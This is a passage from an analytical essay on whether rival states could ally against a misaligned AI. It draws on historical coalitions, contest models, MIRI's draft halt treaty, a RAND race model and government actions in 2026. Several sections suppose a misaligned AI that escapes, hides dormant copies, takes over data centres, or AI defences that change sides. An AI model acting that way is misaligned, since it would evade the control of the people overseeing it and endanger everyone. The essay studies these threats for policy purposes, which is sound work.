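The allies sent some soldiers to the wrong place because they expected to become rivals, but they still won quickly. Serbia even sent troops and heavy guns to help Bulgaria besiege Adrianople, which fell in March 1913. As in the model where allies earn spoils by fighting, each army had a strong reason to advance, because whoever held a town at the end would be hard to remove.

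The settlement between Serbia and Bulgaria failed when the spoils differed from what they had expected. The great powers insisted on an independent Albania, which deprived Serbia of the Adriatic coast it had hoped for. Serbia wanted compensation in the part of Macedonia promised to Bulgaria, which Serbian troops already controlled. It also pointed to its help at Adrianople and complained that Bulgaria had not sent promised troops to Macedonia, but Bulgaria insisted on the treaty as written.

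Serbia and Greece allied against Bulgaria on 1 June 1913, two days after the peace treaty with the Ottomans. Bulgaria attacked them at the end of the month. Romania then invaded Bulgaria from the north, and the Ottomans took back Adrianople. By August Bulgaria had lost most of what it had wanted in Macedonia.

The March treaty was still useful, because Serbia and Bulgaria might never have fought together without some agreement on Macedonia. It broke down because it divided specific pieces of land and had no provision for an ally that didn't receive its share. The tsar was supposed to arbitrate, but Bulgaria attacked before he had ruled. A formula for dividing whatever the allies won might have worked better, though Serbia would still have had an army in Macedonia.

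### The alliances that never formed

All these cases come from a list biased in favour of cooperation, because a coalition had to form and win to be counted among the 26. Expected rivalry can prevent either. MIRI's list of alliances between rivals has the same bias.

The bias could be large. Suppose 100 pairs of states each face a common enemy. Fifty pairs expect little rivalry after victory. They all ally and win 60 percent of the time, for 30 victories. The other 50 expect bitter rivalry. Only 20 of them ally, and those win 30 percent of the time, for six victories. A historian who studied the 36 winning coalitions would find that five in six had expected little rivalry. But if the pairs that expected bitter rivalry had all allied and won as often as the others, they would have had 30 victories instead of six.

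Diplomatic records sometimes contain evidence of alliances that never formed. In August 1939 Britain and France were negotiating with the Soviet Union over a pact against Germany. Soviet troops could reach the Germans only by crossing Poland or Romania, and Poland refused to let them in, largely because it doubted that they would leave. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union signed a pact with Germany instead. Mistrust between Britain and the Soviet Union and a tempting German offer also contributed, so Polish consent might not have produced an alliance.

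Losing coalitions are easier to find, but studies of shared victory leave them out. Prussia joined Austria against revolutionary France in 1792 but made a separate peace in April 1795, partly to free its army for Poland, where it was competing with Austria and Russia over the last partition. France defeated Austria two years later. Prussia left a losing coalition, as Weisiger's finding would predict, but its rivalry with its partners was one reason the coalition was losing.

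## What changes when the enemy is an AI

Allies who fought each other after a shared victory usually survived, even when they lost. Austria remained a great power after Prussia defeated it in 1866. Bulgaria lost most of Macedonia in 1913 but occupied much of it in 1915, during the First World War. Even the Chinese Nationalists, who lost the mainland, kept Taiwan. A state that can expect to recover from a defeat by its partners has less to fear from them than from an enemy that means to destroy it, which helps explain why the Grand Alliance held together.

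If the allies quarreled after defeating a misaligned AI, the loser might get no second chance. The allies would also be fighting the AI with the same technology they would later compete for, and they might never be certain they had defeated it.

### Spoils that may be permanent

A decisive strategic advantage could lock in the balance of power after victory in a way that earlier military leads did not. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted only four years, because the bomb didn't slow Soviet physicists or speed up American ones. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all future military innovation. Its owner could also use it to build better AI, so the lead might grow while rivals tried to catch up.

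Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most disputes, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecks their power grids, but they would still have their nuclear weapons. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralise their nuclear weapons, by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down whatever they fired. The winner could then forbid everyone else from building competing AI and enforce the ban with AI surveillance. Empires have usually ended because their subjects rebelled or their neighbours grew stronger, and such a government might be able to prevent both.

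Fearon doubts that any AI could disarm a well-armed nuclear power. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that nobody could test a disarming first strike under real conditions, and that the defender has many cheap ways to spoil one, such as using decoys, moving its weapons at random, disconnecting its computers from networks or finding other ways to deliver a bomb. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that loses the later rivalry will be weaker and poorer, but nobody will be able to conquer it. His argument is strong if the leader is only a year or two ahead. It is less reassuring if the leader's AI keeps improving for decades, and it doesn't apply to the great majority of countries, which have no nuclear weapons.

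But whether an ally holds back depends on what its leaders believe. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear that a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike could provoke an attack, even if such a strike is impossible. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

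The contest model gives a rough idea of how much this fear would cost an alliance. The following is a new calculation. As before, each ally suffers a loss L if the enemy, C, wins. Now suppose that an ally also suffers a loss D if its partner beats it in the fight after victory. Each ally then has V + D at stake in that fight, because the loser misses the prize and suffers the loss as well. Two equal players each spend a quarter of what is at stake, so each ally can expect

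V/2 − D/2 − (V + D)/4 = V/4 − 3D/4.

If the AI, C, wins, each ally loses L. Beating C is therefore worth V/4 − 3D/4 + L to each ally when they expect to fight each other afterward, where V is the prize and D is the loss from losing that later fight. If D equals L, this simplifies to (V + L)/4. With V at 450 and both losses at 4,500, victory is worth 1,237.5 to each ally, and the alliance puts a joint effort of 242 into fighting C and wins 73 percent of the time. If the allies instead expect to share the prize peacefully, their joint effort rises to 375 and they win 91 percent of the time.

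| What the allies expect after victory | Chance of winning if C has 450 at stake | Chance of winning if C also loses 4,500 in defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful sharing | 91.3% | 48.8% |
| A fight with no added loss for the loser (D = 0) | 91.1% | 48.2% |
| A fight half as bad to lose as the war (D = 2,250) | 86.7% | 37.1% |
| A fight as bad to lose as the war (D = 4,500) | 73.3% | 20.0% |
| A fight a third worse to lose than the war (D = 6,000) | 20.0% | 2.2% |

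The 20 percent in the fourth row is the figure from the basic model. If every player loses 4,500 from any defeat, then every contest is for 4,950 instead of 450, and the severity of the threat no longer helps the alliance. The allies in the last row fear each other more than they fear the AI. They have little reason to beat it, because victory would lead them to fight each other.

A more valuable prize hurts the alliance's chance of winning much less than a worse defeat does. If V rose to 4,500 and D stayed at zero, the expected fight would lower that chance only from 60 to 56 percent. The alliance also does much better if its members think they might avoid the fight. If they put the chance of the fight at one half, with D at 4,500, they would win 87 percent of the time against an AI with 450 at stake, and 38 percent against one that also had 4,500 to lose.

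Whether a grave threat overrides rivalry therefore depends on how the two defeats compare, and people who take AI seriously disagree about that. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state which builds and controls a highly capable AI threatens the survival of its peers, just as a state that loses control of one endangers everybody. That puts D close to L. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, think humanity could probably survive an extreme concentration of power but not a misaligned superintelligence. Citizens of a defeated country might agree with MIRI, since people under foreign rule are alive and may one day be free. The country's leaders, who decide how much to contribute, might not, because they could expect to lose office, and perhaps their lives, in either case.

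Permanent spoils also make an advance agreement to share peacefully far more valuable, and more tempting to break. If losing the later fight brings no added loss, a trusted promise to share hardly matters. If that loss is as bad as defeat by the AI, the promise raises the alliance's chance by 18 percentage points, or by almost 29 if the AI has as much to lose as its opponents.

### Defences that are also spoils

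A Soviet tank used against Germany in 1944 would still have been useful against the West in 1946. Similarly, an AI system that a government builds to hunt a misaligned AI would give that government a lead over its allies after the victory. But unlike a tank, the AI system might change sides by itself. In Niou and Zeigler's model, mistrust strengthens an alliance because allies who fear each other buy more arms. That result may not hold for arms that can join the enemy.

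Some of an ally's extra effort may end up helping the enemy AI, because the new systems are themselves misaligned or because the enemy takes over the data centres that run them. In a contest model, extra effort helps the alliance only if the share that goes to the enemy is smaller than the enemy's current chance of winning. That limit is half when the two sides are equal, and a tenth when the alliance already has a 90% chance of winning. A strong alliance should therefore be especially careful about building more powerful AI, but an ally thinking about its position after the war will want to build it anyway.

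Something similar can happen before any AI escapes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the careful country has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which stands for loss of control, misuse and great-power war.

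If a country accelerates while its rival is careful, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and suffers c. If the gain is larger than c, each country accelerates whatever it expects the other to do, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the paper's title. If c is larger than the gain, each country prefers to be careful as long as the other is too.

Abraham and colleagues give no estimates, so the numbers here are invented. Let A be 100, B 20 and x 30 percent. Accelerating then gains a country 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is 10, both countries accelerate, and each ends up 10 worse off than if both had been careful. If c is 30, restraint is possible but fragile, because a country gains from it only if it thinks the other is more than 16/30, or 53 percent, likely to show restraint too.

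In the RAND model, second place always has some value, since a country can adopt AGI that another developed. But the formula depends only on the difference in value between first and second place, and fear of domination widens it. If coming second meant subjection, valued at −100, a country would gain 40 by accelerating, and a shared risk of 30 would no longer be enough to restrain anyone. This is the effect of D again, and here it makes a misaligned AI more likely to exist.

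In another version of the model, the two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives and the game ends. They also earn something each round, and restraint can last if careful development earns them enough. With c at 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.7 more per round than a country could earn by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 6 more. Restraint therefore gets harder as AGI comes closer, because the countries can expect fewer rounds of these earnings.

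The model probably exaggerates the pressure to race in one respect. In the model, the first country to accelerate creates all the risk, so the other adds no danger by following. In reality, a second reckless programme would plausibly make disaster more likely, which would give a government more reason not to copy its rival. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries see the same risks, and they note that their model leaves out second-mover advantages.

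Allies may also protect their AI from each other in ways that help a misaligned one. Mueller lists hardening and concealing AGI facilities among the ways to discourage a rival from attacking them. But the first step in containing a misaligned AI is to cut it off from power and networks, and a hidden data centre with its own power supply is built to resist that. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want rivals to deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They recommend open data centres far from cities, so that the threat stays credible and an attack would kill few people. If this worked, no ally could easily use victory over an AI to dominate the others. A government losing the race would have good reason to keep its data centres open to attack only if the leader did the same.

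Inspection is harder for the same reason. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, note that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors who check one will learn military and economic secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, with separate hardware or verifiable markings. This might help allies divide their tasks, but they still would not know which of each other's ordinary-looking systems could win the race after the war.

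Some defences weaken the AI without giving any ally much of a lead over the others, such as patching software, measuring the electricity that data centres draw, and searching old machines for hidden copies. Allies who distrusted each other could still do a great deal of this work together. Tasks that involve the most capable models are the ones they would be tempted to do alone or not at all.

### A victory without a date

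The Grand Alliance knew when it had won, because German commanders signed a surrender. If a misaligned AI might have left dormant copies behind, its opponents could argue for years about whether the war was over. Agreeing on when to end a halt to AI development would be even harder.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, describes what such a halt would involve. Governments would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), a limit that some models in 2025 had already exceeded. Training runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

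The halt would last until development was safe, which MIRI says could take decades. MIRI leaves the details open but suggests possible conditions for ending it: a record of researchers solving alignment problems over several years, broad agreement that their methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under international monitoring.

Those details matter to a government that expects the race to resume. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council. Neither could permanently relax the limits without the other's consent, so whichever expected to lose a renewed race could keep the halt going. The country that expected to win would then be tempted to leave, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) mentions a procedure for orderly withdrawal. One side's withdrawal could therefore end the halt before alignment was solved.

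MIRI admits that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Giving up that lead is a small sacrifice if it was never going to be decisive, but it would seem enormous to an American government that expected those six months to let it dominate the future. China would also have to give up its hope of overtaking the United States.

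The draft also lets countries keep their existing chips under monitoring. This makes joining easier to accept, because a member that distrusts its partner can keep the chips it would need to compete with it later. But it also lets a member restart AI development quickly. MIRI concedes that a country without chips or the factories to make them might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others far longer to react.

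Holding back would be easiest in research. According to estimates that MIRI cites, better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of AI ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and could fall below the level at which monitoring begins. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. MIRI thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and it proposes monitoring them through interviews, whistleblowers and spies.

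A government preparing for the end of the halt could secretly employ a few hundred of them. They would need little hardware, and their discoveries would be most valuable on the day the limits were lifted. Chiang's best troops around the Communist base served a similar purpose, but they were much easier to see.

One advantage of a long halt is that a distant quarrel affects present decisions less. A government that discounts the future at 5 percent a year will give a fight that is certain to come in 30 years less than a quarter of the weight of one today. But members of a halt could not be sure of 30 quiet years. If the halt has a 5 percent chance each year of breaking down into open rivalry, it has only about a one in five chance of lasting 30 years, and the same government should give that rivalry half the weight of one today.

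Belief in the danger may also fade during a halt. Churchill and Roosevelt did not have to persuade anyone in 1943 that Germany was still a threat. A successful halt would produce no attacks and fewer alarming new abilities, and leaders who had not signed it might wonder why it was needed. A thirty-year halt would require the consent of at least four American presidents. The view that a grave threat overrides rivalry therefore fits a halt less well than a war, which strengthens the case for agreeing on the later order before the halt begins. The members could at least agree at the outset on who will judge whether AI is safe enough, and on what each may do when the limits are lifted.

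### What governments did and said in 2026

Donald Trump said in July that whoever won the AI race would probably "win, period", which sounds like a prediction that the winner would keep its gains permanently. He also said that America's goal "must be to dominate the future", in comments that GCSP, the Geneva security centre, reproduced in August. A Chinese official who took these words literally would give D a very high value.

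But Trump has said little to suggest that he sees a common enemy. He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a news report on the September summit in Washington. The summit produced the incident channel and a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS News in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Within a week of the summit, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star reported in *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

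On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House accord. The voluntary accord provides for independent audits and internal controls, and Trump plans a ten-member board to oversee safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump used the same occasion to support building data centres faster. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Companies that compete fiercely can accept common audits without falling behind one another if all of them comply. The accord does not require any of them to give up a lead, and it does not bind their Chinese competitors.

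The US and Chinese governments moved slightly closer in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Scott Bessent expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He wanted to prevent misunderstandings and warned against illusions about the two countries' differences. After the meeting in Shenzhen, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which may mean little more than the rule that humans must take part in military decisions.

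Meanwhile, the US and China kept competing. The chip restrictions Washington announced that week also covered overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne. He also said China was ordering few of the American chips it was still allowed to buy, because it was trying to develop its own. That effort could make a later halt harder to verify, since MIRI's plan for tracking new chips relies on only a few places making them.

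The two countries also quarrelled over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. The dispute is mainly about who profits from expensive research, but it could get in the way of joint safety work. A government that fears copying will hesitate to let the other side's testers question its best models at length.

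Britain has asked for more. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve the public and be kept from criminals. Britain has also offered to help other countries through its AI Security Institute. None of this would require a government to give up a lead in AI, and Britain has less of one than the United States or China.

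Most of this record would look the same if nobody expected the allies to fight each other after winning. Washington began restricting China's access to advanced chips in 2022, when hardly any officials were discussing an alliance against a misaligned AI. Companies would object to distillation even if AI were perfectly safe. Trump's refusal to work with China on safety is poor evidence about how rivalry affects allies, because a president who sees no threat from AI has no reason to join an effort against it, whether or not he expects a rivalry afterward.

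His reluctance in September to add new guardrails, which The Straits Times attributed to a wish to preserve American leadership, is more relevant. So far, both governments have agreed only to measures that don't weaken their competitive positions. Allies who expected to become rivals would behave this way, but so would competitors who doubted the danger. Distinguishing the two would require a case in which a government openly acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but still refused a verifiable limit because of what its partner might do afterwards. Dario Amodei's September essay came close by calling for both cooperating with China and slowing it down, but he runs a company and cannot make commitments for the United States.
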